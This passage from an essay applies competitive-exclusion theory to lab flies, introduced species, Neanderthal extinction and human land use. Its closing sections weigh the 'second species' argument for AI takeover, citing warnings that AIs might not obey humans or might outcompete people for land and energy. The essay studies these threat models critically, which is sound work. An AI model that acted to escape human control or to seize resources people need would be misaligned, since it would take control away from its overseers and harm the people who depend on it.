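When the temperature rose steadily, the theory predicted that populations would die out about two generations later than they did, an error equivalent to 0.8°C of warming. This is a large error because the experiment lasted only ten generations, and almost all the populations had died out by the end. At the point when the average population died out, the theory still predicted that coexistence was the most likely outcome. Individual vials also varied so much that even a perfect forecast of the average would have been wrong by several generations for many of them.

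The forecast was probably late because Chesson's condition leaves out random births and deaths. The vials that still had flies held only about 20 females on average, so chance could eliminate a population early, and no flies could arrive from elsewhere to replace it, as they might in a forest. The simulation allowed for chance, which probably helped it get closer to the observed dates.

The simulation was worse at predicting the effect of competition. When temperatures rose steadily, the competitor made the loss happen about a generation and a half earlier, but the simulation predicted almost no difference. The theory correctly predicted that competition would be harmful, and that competition and temperature swings together would do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

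Terry fitted and tested the model on the same flies, so the forecasts were not fully independent. When he refitted the model for the highland species without the vials that had both a steady temperature rise and a competitor, the predicted limit rose from about 26.7°C to 27.4°C. The flies would have reached that temperature in generation 9 or 10, more than three generations after the average loss. He considered the two predictions comparable given their wide margins of error, but the forecast from the stricter test was further from the observed result.

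Forecasts of which species will win have a better record, at least where ecologists know what limits each species and have measured how well it copes with the shortage. The tests of resource competition among algae mostly matched predictions, and Connell's work explains why *Balanus* wins on the lower shore and loses at the top. Adler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hart and others in which short trials correctly indicated how abundant competing species would later become. But these forecasts apply only to the conditions where ecologists took the measurements, and nobody has shown that the theory can reliably predict when a species will be displaced in the wild.

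Most of the evidence also comes from species that already share a habitat, which makes it less useful for judging a newcomer. These species may be the ones whose niches differed enough for them to coexist, with the others already gone. Buche and colleagues point out that studies of species with no history of living together have found that fitness differences matter more. A resident species' survival may therefore depend more on the size of an unfamiliar competitor's advantage than it does among the 953 pairs.

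## How often do introduced competitors eliminate native species?

Introduced species provide a closer test of what happens when an unfamiliar competitor arrives. Most of the native species had never encountered the newcomer, so it had not already eliminated the most vulnerable ones. More than 37,000 introduced species now sustain themselves in the wild, according to *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research. These species are not a representative sample of encounters between competitors, because failed introductions often leave no record and many newcomers settle where people have already disturbed the land. Some also eat or infect native species instead of competing with them.

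### Many new plants, few extinct ones

Introduced predators and diseases have caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, found surprisingly few extinctions attributable to competition. He suggested that either competition takes longer than predation to cause extinction, or introduced species mainly threaten species at other levels of the food web, such as their prey. Davis concluded that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction worldwide, or even within most communities.

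Five years later, the ecologist Dov Sax and the marine biologist Steven Gaines analysed all the documented extinctions of vertebrates linked to introduced species. Predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of them, The New York Times (2008) reported. Competition may not explain all of the remaining fifth, since introduced species also spread disease and alter habitats. Sax explained the predators' larger share by saying, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor can eliminate a native species only by winning in every habitat the native can use. In Hutchinson's scheme, the small finch can retreat to seeds that the medium finch cannot eat, but eating those seeds would not protect it from a hawk.

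In 2008, New Zealand had 22,000 non-native plant species. Most depended on gardeners and farmers, but 2,069 had naturalised, meaning that they had spread on their own. The country had 2,065 native plant species, and botanists had documented three extinctions, or about one for every 690 naturalised species. Introduced plants may not have caused all three.

If every niche in New Zealand had been full, each new species could have established itself only by eliminating a native one, and more than 2,000 natives would have disappeared. Sax and Gaines found the same pattern on all six islands and island groups they studied, where plants had naturalised at a steady pace for two centuries and the total number of species had doubled. Sax took this as evidence that the islands were not yet full.

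In Hawaii, 40 introduced species of freshwater fish have become established, and all five native species are still there. James Brown, an ecologist at the University of New Mexico, accepted that introduced species can push natives out of much of their original habitat, but argued that the natives survive because they remain the better competitors in certain refuges. If he is right, the introduced fish have displaced the natives without eliminating them, and a count of extinctions would not show this.

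### The global record since 2008

The IPBES figures combine every mechanism by which introduced species contribute to extinctions, so they do not measure the effect of competition alone. Roy and colleagues report that introduced species contributed to 60% of the recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions in which they were a major cause took place on islands. In many cases, people were also hunting the species or clearing its habitat. The totals also include extinctions caused by predators, such as that of the Guam flycatcher, a bird that died out because of the introduced brown tree snake.

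Roy and colleagues also break down the ways in which introduced species harm natives, whether or not the natives die out:

| How introduced species harm natives | Share of documented harm |
|---|---|
| Changing the ecosystem, such as its soil or water | 27% |
| Competition | 24% |
| Predation | 18% |
| Eating plants | 12% |

Competition therefore appears more often than predation among documented harms, although predators caused most of the vertebrate extinctions that Sax and Gaines examined. One explanation is that competitors often make a native species scarcer without eliminating it. However, the percentages count reports of harm, and some kinds of harm may be easier to detect than others.

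*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also describes introduced predators as far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. It lists introduced species as a cause in 261 of 782 animal extinctions (33%) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (25%). Both shares are well below the IPBES figure of 60%, so the size of the overall toll is uncertain. A more recent review of one oceanic island, *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*, uses the IPBES totals but gives 16% as the share of extinctions to which introduced species contributed, whereas in the IPBES assessment 16% is the share they caused alone.

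Local losses are more common. Roy and colleagues count at least 218 introduced species that have eliminated native species from particular places, in 1,215 documented cases. Those 218 are about 0.6% of all established introduced species. Ricciardi, Hoopes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Progress toward understanding the ecological impacts of nonnative species* that nobody has studied the effects of the vast majority of invasions, so the true share must be higher. If researchers had missed nine out of every ten species that cause local losses, the share would still be only about 6%, including predators and diseases as well as competitors.

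### Extinctions that have not happened yet

Ecologists were arguing over these counts before Davis's paper. In 1981 Daniel Simberloff found little evidence that introductions had caused extinctions. Bruce Herbold and Peter Moyle replied in 1986 that extinction can take a long time, so few extinctions over a short period need not mean that introduced species had done little harm. They also objected that Simberloff had concentrated on disturbed landscapes, where they expected less harm, and had combined islands with mainlands.

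An extinction debt is the future loss of species that past changes have already made inevitable. In *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, a study of Californian grasslands, Gilbert and Levine (2013) found that introduced plants reduce native plants' seed production and make it harder for them to spread between the remaining patches of habitat. Both effects raise the risk of extinction, but extinction can take hundreds of years.

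The earlier model of plants colonising empty sites can show why it takes so long. Suppose that a native wildflower lives in scattered patches of ground. The share of patches it occupies (*p*) and its colonisation rate (*c*) work as before, but *m* is now the rate at which it dies out in occupied patches, and only a fraction *h* of all patches suit it:

dp/dt = cp(h − p) − mp

The wildflower can increase when rare only if *ch* is greater than *m*. In an invented example, all of 200 patches suit it, *c* is 0.05 per year and *m* is 0.02. It settles in 60% of them, or 120 patches. An introduced grass then quickly takes over half of the patches, leaving the wildflower in 60, and reduces its seed production so that *c* falls to 0.03. Now *ch* is 0.015, which is less than *m*. The wildflower is certain to disappear, but the model gives it centuries:

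| Years after the grass takes over | Patches the wildflower still occupies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 21 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 400 | 3 |
| 600 | 1 |

A botanist who surveyed the area after 50 years would find the wildflower in 33 patches and record no extinction. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* concludes that in many parts of the world, too little time has passed to observe the full impact of introduced plants. Simulations by Catford and colleagues also predict that abundances change gradually before any species disappears.

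An extinction debt is hard to disprove because the extinction could always happen later. Brown said that when he asked whether introduced fish had eliminated any natives from a river, people usually began by answering "Not yet", as if extinction were bound to follow. The wildflower model makes a prediction that a survey could test sooner. If the debt is real, the native should keep disappearing from patches faster than it colonises new ones, even after the grass has stopped spreading. If the native instead settles at a lower but stable number of patches, the grass has displaced it from some patches without committing it to extinction. Ricciardi and colleagues note that the effects of an invasion often level off, and sometimes weaken, as native enemies adapt to the newcomer or the resident species adjust in other ways.

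For plants, a count of extinct species also misses most of the decline that precedes extinction. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that no native plant is known to have died out entirely because of introduced plants. They describe six thresholds on the path to extinction, from the point when a population loses individuals faster than it replaces them to the death of the last individual and the last seed. Some seeds may survive in the soil for more than 400 years, so botanists can rarely be sure that a species has crossed the final threshold. Downey and Richardson argue that many native plants have crossed the earlier ones.

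At a study site in New Zealand, 24% of the native plant species disappeared over 26 years of invasion by *Clematis vitalba*, a climbing vine from Europe. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous plants and 21% of the ferns, but none of the tall trees. These losses do not add to the country's count of three documented plant extinctions, because the species can still grow elsewhere. Local losses are therefore a better guide than national extinctions to whether a newcomer will displace its neighbours.

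### Did the newcomer cause the loss?

When a native species declines after a newcomer arrives, the newcomer may not be the cause. Ecologists ask whether an introduced species is the driver of a change or a passenger that benefits from something else that harmed the natives, such as farming or a warmer climate. Removing a passenger would not bring the natives back.

The Pacific rat in New Zealand shows that even a sudden loss can be hard to attribute to competition. For about 600 years the species was the only rodent there. It disappeared from most of the North Island in the 1850s and most of the South Island in the 1890s, while Norway rats and house mice from European ships were spreading. Early European observers blamed the Norway rats, but *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* describes more recent computer modelling in which the absence of Pacific rats from islands is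 more strongly linked with the presence of a third rat species, the ship rat. European rats may have competed with Pacific rats, eaten them or both. Yet all three rat species live together elsewhere in the Pacific, and on Stewart Island, south of the mainland, where there are no mice or stoats, so high overlap among the rats can't be the whole explanation.

An introduced species' effect can depend on where it arrives. In the Black Sea, the sea walnut, a jelly-like marine animal, depleted the tiny animals that anchovies eat and contributed to the collapse of the anchovy population. Roy and colleagues report that nothing similar happened after the sea walnut invaded the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

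### Geckos that disappeared within 12 years

The giant Madagascar day gecko reached Mauritius through the pet trade in the early 1990s. It grows to as much as 30 centimetres, nearly twice the length of the four native day geckos that survive on the main island. In May 2011, Buckland, Cole and colleagues (*Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko*, 2014) surveyed 10 sites where the giant gecko lived and 11 where they believed it was absent, counting geckos six times in a day at each. They recorded 32 sightings of native geckos at the invaded sites and 441 at the others.

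After allowing for geckos they had missed, Buckland and colleagues estimated an average of 1.6 native geckos at each invaded site and 13.3 at each uninvaded site. They found no natives at four of the ten invaded sites. People who lived nearby said that the natives had disappeared less than 12 years after the giant geckos arrived. The survey compared different sites rather than the same sites before and after the invasion, but the researchers had matched nearly all the invaded sites with similar uninvaded ones.

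Niche overlap alone would have predicted a smaller loss. The researchers used climate, terrain and vegetation to map where each species could live, and found that only 15% of the natives' combined range also suited the giant gecko. Where the species met, they were active in the same places at the same times, but the giant gecko could probably eat larger prey because of its size and leave smaller prey for the natives. Mauritius also once had its own large day gecko, Günther's gecko, which lived alongside most or all of the smaller species until people arrived and changed the island. It now survives only on an offshore islet.

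But the giant gecko also eats native geckos, and it was often aggressive towards them at the flowers and oozing tree sap where both feed. Buckland and colleagues could not say how much of the decline was due to predation and how much to competition. Overlap matters in either case, because the giant gecko can eat or chase away only the geckos it meets. The 15% may also understate the danger, since the giant gecko was still spreading. In Madagascar it lives at altitudes of up to 900 metres, higher than any point on Mauritius.

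### Squirrels and a virus

Grey squirrels, which people brought to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, have replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. The two species share woodland and food, and niche overlap has had some success in explaining the outcome in this case. Ricciardi and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Bryce and others that used overlap to account for why reds coexist with greys in some areas but are excluded by them in others.

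Grey squirrels also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills red squirrels. It could eliminate reds that would survive competition alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a few reds in a wood full of greys would still increase by 10% a year because the two species differ enough in what they eat and where they feed. If the virus kills an extra 15% of the reds each year, their numbers are multiplied annually by 1.10 × 0.85, or about 0.94, until they disappear.

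Measuring how much food red and grey squirrels share would not reveal the danger from the squirrelpox virus that greys can carry. The virus limits only the reds, so it gives the greys an advantage that does not depend on a shared resource. To separate its effect from that of competition, ecologists need to compare woods where greys carry the virus with woods where they do not.

### Two foxes in one city

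The endangered San Joaquin kit fox normally lives in dry parts of California, but several hundred live in the city of Bakersfield. Larger, non-native red foxes live there too, and red foxes elsewhere kill smaller foxes and take over their dens. Cypher, Deatherage and colleagues (2022), in *Intraguild Competition between Endangered Kit Foxes and a Novel Predator*, analysed 720 kit fox droppings and 763 red fox droppings. The two diets had an overlap of 0.986, on a scale where 1 means identical. Kit foxes had previously used at least nine of ten dens that red foxes were using.

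Cypher and colleagues found no sign that the red foxes were harming the kit fox population, even though the two species' diet overlap, if treated as a competition coefficient, would imply that the kit foxes were close to elimination. The city provides plenty of rubbish, dropped food and pet food as well as wild prey, so food probably isn't limiting. Each kit fox also has about a dozen dens in its home range and can usually do without one of them.

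The overlap figure depends partly on how the researchers grouped the food. They used five broad categories, so a gopher and a ground squirrel both counted as "mammal". Pocket gopher remains appeared in 32% of the red fox droppings but only 7% of the kit fox droppings. Kit foxes ate rubbish more often, perhaps because they spend more time around schools and shops.

Kit foxes also seem to avoid red foxes. In camera surveys from 2015 to 2021, kit foxes appeared in 11 of the 17 one-kilometre squares that red foxes used at some point. But a kit fox appeared in the same square in the same year on only three of the 33 occasions when a red fox appeared. The cameras recorded red foxes on 71 nights, and a kit fox visited the same camera on only one of those nights. Researchers tracked 229 kit foxes by radio collar between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 78 died, but no death was definitely due to a red fox.

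Red foxes and kit foxes may not always coexist so easily. Red foxes were scarce in Bakersfield, appearing in only four to eight surveyed squares each year, and a larger population might take more food and dens. Mange, a skin disease caused by mites, was also spreading among the kit foxes during the camera surveys, and a smaller kit fox population would meet red foxes less often. In the Arctic, where food can run short, red foxes have reduced the numbers and range of Arctic foxes.

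The foxes had the highest measured overlap of the three pairs, but they are the only pair in which the native species shows no clear sign of displacement. The comparison is rough because the gecko figure measures shared territory and the fox figure measures shared diet. Still, the outcome in each case depended on something the overlap figure left out. The giant gecko is also a predator, the grey squirrel also carries a disease, and the kit fox has enough to eat.

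### Do residents "almost never survive"?

The record since people began moving species around the world does not support Moravec's claim that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, if surviving means avoiding extinction. In New Zealand, 2,062 of 2,065 native plant species still survived in 2008, after more than 2,000 introduced species had naturalised. For his claim to hold there, the great majority of the surviving natives would have to be already headed for extinction (an extinction debt). Even where *Clematis vitalba* invaded, about three-quarters of the native plant species were still present after 26 years.

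Moravec could reply that most naturalised plants are not superior competitors. That is probably true, but the claim is then circular unless biologists can identify a superior competitor before they know the outcome. Size and fighting ability provide one independent test. The red fox is larger than the kit fox and a better fighter, yet the two species have lived side by side in Bakersfield for at least two decades.

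Moravec's evidence came from an ancient migration, but other ancient migrations had different results. About 3.5 million years ago, as the Arctic warmed, many molluscs spread from the North Pacific into the North Atlantic. The diversity of Atlantic molluscs rose, according to The New York Times, and Brown said that the fossil record almost always shows a net increase after such invasions. Diversity can rise even if some native species die out. Anthony Ricciardi, an ecologist at McGill University, warned against using the past to predict the effects of modern introductions, because people move species much faster than they spread naturally, and to places they could never have reached on their own. Natural migration, he said, could not have brought 35 European mammals to New Zealand.

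Moravec's claim is closer to the truth for a single site than for a whole species. A native species can vanish within decades from a small island, or from a wood where the introduced competitor also brings a disease. But over the few centuries that biologists have observed, native species facing introduced competitors have declined or lost territory much more often than they have died out.

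## What happened to species whose resources humans took?

When *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa into Europe, it met the Neanderthals, another kind of human, whose needs were probably closer to ours than any other animal's. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia since at least 430,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). The two species overlapped in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago. Neanderthals had disappeared across Europe by about 40,000 years ago, according to *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*.

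*Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* suggests that some may have survived longer in southern Iberia, until perhaps 36,000 years ago, in an area *H. sapiens* had not yet colonised. If so, the area was a refuge in Hutchinson's sense. However, *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* says the date of their extinction in Iberia is still uncertain.

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both hunted large plant-eating animals. Neanderthal bones contain a lot of nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen that builds up along the food chain, which suggests a diet rich in meat. Some researchers have proposed that fly larvae from rotting carcasses contributed to the high levels. Guil‐Guerrero (2026), in *Reassessing the Larval Consumption Hypothesis in Neanderthal Diet*, calculated that larvae would often have had to supply more than 40% of the Neanderthals' protein to explain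 those levels, and in many scenarios more than 100%, so larvae can't be the whole explanation. But even if both species lived mainly on big game, they competed for it only where it was scarce. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links their coexistence to the number of herbivores the land could support.

### Did a better competitor replace the Neanderthals?

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, argued that competition with *H. sapiens* caused the Neanderthals' extinction. They treated each group's way of making tools and settling the land as if it were a species, and used a computer program to find the climate and terrain that its dated sites had in common. They did this for a mostly mild period before 40,200 years ago, a very cold, dry one, and a mild one from 38,600 to 36,500 years ago. The areas that suited Neanderthals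 and *H. sapiens* overlapped broadly in the first two periods, but by the third, Neanderthals remained only around the Mediterranean.

Banks and colleagues then took the conditions in which Neanderthals had lived during the cold period, mapped where they occurred in the mild period that followed, and found that the suitable area had grown. Neanderthals were losing territory while *H. sapiens* spread, even though the climate was improving for Neanderthals. In Hutchinson's terms, their realised niche was shrinking while their fundamental niche covered more of Europe than before.

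This result depends on only five Neanderthal sites from the last period. The conditions from the cold period correctly predicted three or four of them, depending on how strictly Banks and colleagues defined a suitable area. Chance could explain this (p-values of 0.06 to 0.14), although they described it as significant. Also, by current dating, most Neanderthals had disappeared before the last period began.

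Axel Timmermann, a climate physicist, simulated Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* moving across Ice Age Eurasia, eating the same food and occasionally interbreeding. He could switch abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off, according to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), he reported that the simulated extinction was realistic only if *H. sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In the simulations, abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole.

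The model does not identify the advantage *H. sapiens* had. The IBS Center for Climate Physics suggests better hunting, higher fertility or stronger resistance to disease. Disease resistance would have helped *H. sapiens* as squirrelpox helps grey squirrels, without making the species better at finding food.

In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) asked whether a small group of newcomers could exclude a larger resident population. They added each species' level of culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains that culture and population size can reinforce each other because larger populations preserve and accumulate more skills, and better skills support more people. One population may therefore stay small with simple tools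 while another stays large with advanced ones.

In a model by Gilpin and colleagues, a difference in culture could let a smaller population of modern humans exclude a larger Neanderthal population, even if the two species were equally intelligent. Exclusion was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, or when the competition coefficients depended on the gap in culture. The model shows that archaeologists' cultural explanation is possible, but does not establish that it is correct.

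### Could the Neanderthals have lost to an equal?

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives neither species any advantage. In the model, bands of hunter-gatherers die out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over each vacant territory. Bands of *H. sapiens* occasionally arrive from Africa. Most leave no lasting descendants, but more keep arriving. In the main version of the model, no Neanderthals arrive from outside Europe, so they cannot return once their last European band dies out.

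Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. If neither species has an advantage, the descendants of each *H. sapiens* band that settles have a one-in-100 chance of eventually holding every territory. If 500 bands settle over the centuries and their chances are independent, the probability that none succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with an estimated 12,000 years of coexistence in Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. With 5,000 people in Europe living in bands of 50, they could reject chance alone as an explanation only if a territory passed to another band less than once in about 500 years. A shorter period of coexistence would leave less time for the same result to occur by chance.

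In this model, the species compete but neither is superior. Any band can take over any empty territory, so the species' niches overlap completely and their fitness ratio is 1. A species can still replace an equally competitive resident population if more of its members keep arriving from outside.

Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, they estimated how much prey each part of Europe could support and simulated the people living there. Climate rarely eliminated the Neanderthals unless the *H. sapiens* population grew large, according to *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026). The arrival of *H. sapiens* made extinction more likely even when they had no advantage, and connections between groups most influenced how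 stable each population was. Sawczuk (2026) reports in *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* that competition for resources may have been enough, without better technology or direct fighting.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, proposed that Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from *H. sapiens*. Neanderthal populations were already small before *H. sapiens* arrived, so inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck could have eliminated them. Allee effects occur when members of a small population do worse because, for example, they struggle to find mates.

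DNA from 27 Neanderthals in Belgium and France weakens the case for inbreeding, at least in that region. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of the mating between close relatives that researchers had detected in Neanderthals from the Altai mountains of Siberia. Harmful mutations also did not accumulate over time. However, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found that Europe's last Neanderthals were genetically very similar and mostly descended from a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago.

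Interbreeding could have made Neanderthals disappear as a distinct group without anyone starving. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* that repeated small immigrations of *H. sapiens* could replace almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. If 1% of the parents in each 25-year generation were newcomers, less than 2% of the original ancestry would remain after 10,000 years. But the two species overlapped in northwestern Europe for less time than that, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent *H. sapiens* ancestry in the Neanderthals they studied there.

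Climate alone is also an unlikely cause. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that suitable territory was stable or growing while the Neanderthal population shrank. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, likewise found that good habitat persisted. They doubted that competition was the main cause, because slight differences in habitat preference would have reduced the effect of contact where the two species' ranges overlapped. They thought *H. sapiens* might have played a more active part in western Europe, while poorly connected Neanderthal groups in the southeast were more vulnerable to chance and absorption.

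Population size, competition and the environment are hard to separate as causes of the Neanderthals' extinction. Currie and Meneganzin (2022) argue in *Not by demography alone* that population size can't be a stand-alone cause because it interacts with the other two. For instance, a band that had already lost its best hunting ground to newcomers might die out after a bad winter. The arrival of *H. sapiens* probably hastened the extinction, but researchers have not established that our ancestors had to be better at anything for this to happen.

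### Losing land to a species that eats something else

Most of the animals that people have displaced ate different food from us. The ivory-billed woodpecker of the southeastern United States fed largely on beetle larvae in dying trees, and an ecologist who compared its diet with ours would have found no overlap. But people wanted the timber and the land, and by the 1940s loggers had cut down most of the old forest where the bird lived. Its last widely accepted sighting in the country was in 1944. Hunters and collectors had also shot many of the birds, so logging may not have been the only cause.

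Taking part of a species' habitat can be enough to eliminate it. In the patch model from the previous section, the wildflower settled in 60% of the patches when all of them suited it. In the same symbols, its share is *h* − *m*/*c*, where *h* is the fraction of patches that suit it, so its share falls by as much as *h* does. If people build on 30% of the patches, its share falls from 60% to 30%. If they build on 60%, the wildflower disappears, even though 40% of the patches remain suitable, because it can no longer colonise patches as fast as it loses them.

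Overlap has to include everything the weaker species needs, including land, water and nesting places as well as food. Chesson's ρ averages the effects that two species have on each other. Woodpeckers took almost nothing from people, so ρ could be close to zero even though people endangered the birds.

Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people appropriated 25% of the potential plant growth on land in 2005, up from 13% in 1910. The figure includes plants that people harvest or burn, and growth that they prevent by converting land to other uses. IPBES reported in its 2019 global assessment that crops and livestock occupied more than a third of the world's land surface.

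The mass of the world's mammals gives another measure of how much has gone to people and their animals. In 2023, Greenspoon and colleagues estimated it as follows:

| Group | Total mass (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| People | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

Wild land mammals make up about 2% of the total. Some livestock eat extra plant growth from fertiliser and irrigation, so not every tonne of cattle has replaced a tonne of wild animals.

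The 2019 IPBES assessment ranked changes in land and sea use as the largest direct cause of nature's recent decline. Hunting, fishing and other direct exploitation came second, followed by climate change, pollution and invasive species. Invasive species played a large part in recorded extinctions, mostly on islands. They rank last because the ranking also counts shrinking populations and damaged ecosystems elsewhere.

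### Animals that gained from people, and animals that people spared

Some species benefit from living near people. Weissbrod and colleagues reported in 2017 that house mice were living in the settlements of hunter-gatherers in the eastern Mediterranean 15,000 years ago, before farming began. People created a niche for house mice by settling down. At Ain Mallaha, in what is now Israel, house mice displaced a wild mouse species when people stayed for long periods. When people moved around more, the wild mice regained the advantage.

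Unlike house mice, large carnivores needed human goodwill. People exterminated wolves, bears and lynx across much of Europe, largely by killing them deliberately. Governments strengthened their protection in the late twentieth century, notably through the Bern Convention of 1979 and the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992. Chapron and colleagues (2014) found that by the early 2010s about a third of mainland Europe had at least one species of large carnivore, and most of the animals lived outside protected areas. Di Bernardi and colleagues counted at least 21,500 wolves in Europe in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier.

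Along with the law, other changes helped wolves recover: people left the countryside for cities, forests spread and deer became more common. But plentiful deer don't keep wolves alive where farmers are free to shoot or poison them, so the recovery depended partly on people choosing not to use their power to kill wolves.

The exclusion models do not include that choice. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the stronger species' population grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, whatever happens to the weaker species. An ecologist could represent protection as a lower death rate for wolves, but the equations would not explain why people decided to lower it or predict how long they would keep protecting wolves.

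Europe has also lost fairly little livestock by sparing its wolves. Di Bernardi and colleagues estimated that wolves killed about 56,000 domestic animals a year in the European Union, or 0.02% of its livestock, though some farmers suffered much heavier losses than others. In 2025, the European Union weakened the wolf's legal protection, giving national governments more freedom to permit hunting. The wolves' recovery therefore shows that a dominant species can leave room for a weaker one, but not that it would still do so if its own losses were much larger.

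### The second species argument

Some writers on AI use human dominance over other animals to predict AI dominance over humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by Katja Grace and others, sets out the reasoning in three steps. The first is that humans control the world, and usually prevail when they and other animals want the same land, because humans have superior cognitive abilities. The second is that if another "species" surpassed humans in those abilities, humans would lose control of the future, and most of the future's value would be lost. The third is that AI will become that species.

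The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world of much more intelligent machines, a question he calls the gorilla problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the worry as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", although he considers the logic "very far from airtight".

AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument that greater intelligence leads to dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. Calculators outperform people at arithmetic but do not dominate them, so the argument needs to specify which cognitive abilities count. Human dominance may also come from storing and sharing knowledge through culture rather than individual intelligence.

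The history of land use supports the objection about culture. People's innate intelligence can hardly have changed between 1910 and 2005, yet the share of plant growth they appropriated almost doubled. The total rose because the population roughly quadrupled, while better technology reduced the amount each person appropriated by about half. A defender of the argument could reply that AI might also accumulate knowledge, and do so faster than people.

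The Neanderthals' extinction alone can't show that human intelligence was decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why the Neanderthals did not "flick the off switch to humanity", and answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats. But Gilpin and colleagues reproduced the Neanderthals' replacement in a model where both species were equally intelligent, and Kolodny and Feldman did so in a model where neither had an advantage. Neither result rules out a role for intelligence.

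Intelligence also can't explain why people's effects on other animals differ so much, since people are far more intelligent than woodpeckers, wolves, cattle and house mice alike. The woodpecker lost its forest, while wolves recovered once people stopped killing so many of them. Cattle multiplied because people eat them, and house mice because people store grain. These differences came from what people wanted and what they were willing to leave alone.

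In his remarks about merging people with machines, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected conflict if two species "both want the same thing and only one can have it". The shared demand causes the conflict, though superior intelligence might determine who wins. In Chesson's terms, shared demand creates the overlap, and intelligence can increase the fitness difference. Even a thousandfold advantage does no harm if there is no overlap, but it can make a very slight overlap fatal.

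The argument is stronger as a warning about control than as a prediction of extinction. Gorillas still exist, but humans largely decide whether they keep their forests. For AI to displace people as loggers displaced the woodpecker, it would also have to want the land, energy or materials that people need, and take them without restraint. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sets a similar condition when he warns that humanity could lose control if AIs "don't want to obey us".

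## Does the principle apply to AI systems that people build and depend on?

Calling AI a second species doesn't specify what its members would be. The exclusion models describe populations whose members produce more of their own kind until something they need runs short. Gause could count individual *Paramecium* cells. An AI model is a file that people copy and run on machines that people build and pay for. Whether AI could exclude anyone depends partly on whether the files or the machines are counted as its members.

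### What would the competing population be?

There are at least three candidates:

| Population | How it multiplies | What it inherits | What limits its growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineages | People or programs copy the model, almost without error | Design, training data, behaviour | Computing power, customers |
| Installed computing power | Earnings and investment pay for more machines | Very little, since one chip can run many different models | Chips, electricity, land, money |
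| Firms and states that use AI | They expand, merge and open new branches | Rules, skills and habits, many of them copied from rivals | Customers or taxpayers, labour, energy, land |

A model lineage is a family of AI models that share a training method or the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Lineages come closest to biological populations because developers produce many variants and the successful ones spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares this process to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology. This resembles competitive exclusion, with one browser displacing another. One model lineage can likewise eliminate another without taking resources that people need to live.

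What people could lose to AI depends more on the total amount of machinery. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) measures the AI population this way, counting the computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model as one individual, or "instance". An instance's offspring are the additional instances its earnings pay for. This population needs electricity and land, so it can bid against people for them. But its inherited traits belong to the lineage, not the hardware, and an owner can replace a harmful model with a harmless one on the same chips.

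Firms and states fit the biological pattern least well. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* classes empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection because they grow without distinct acts of reproduction. Firms also consist of people, so if a company that runs on AI outbids everyone else for energy, its owners gain and it displaces people with no stake in it. Mohseni (2026) similarly argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the relationship is the people who control it.

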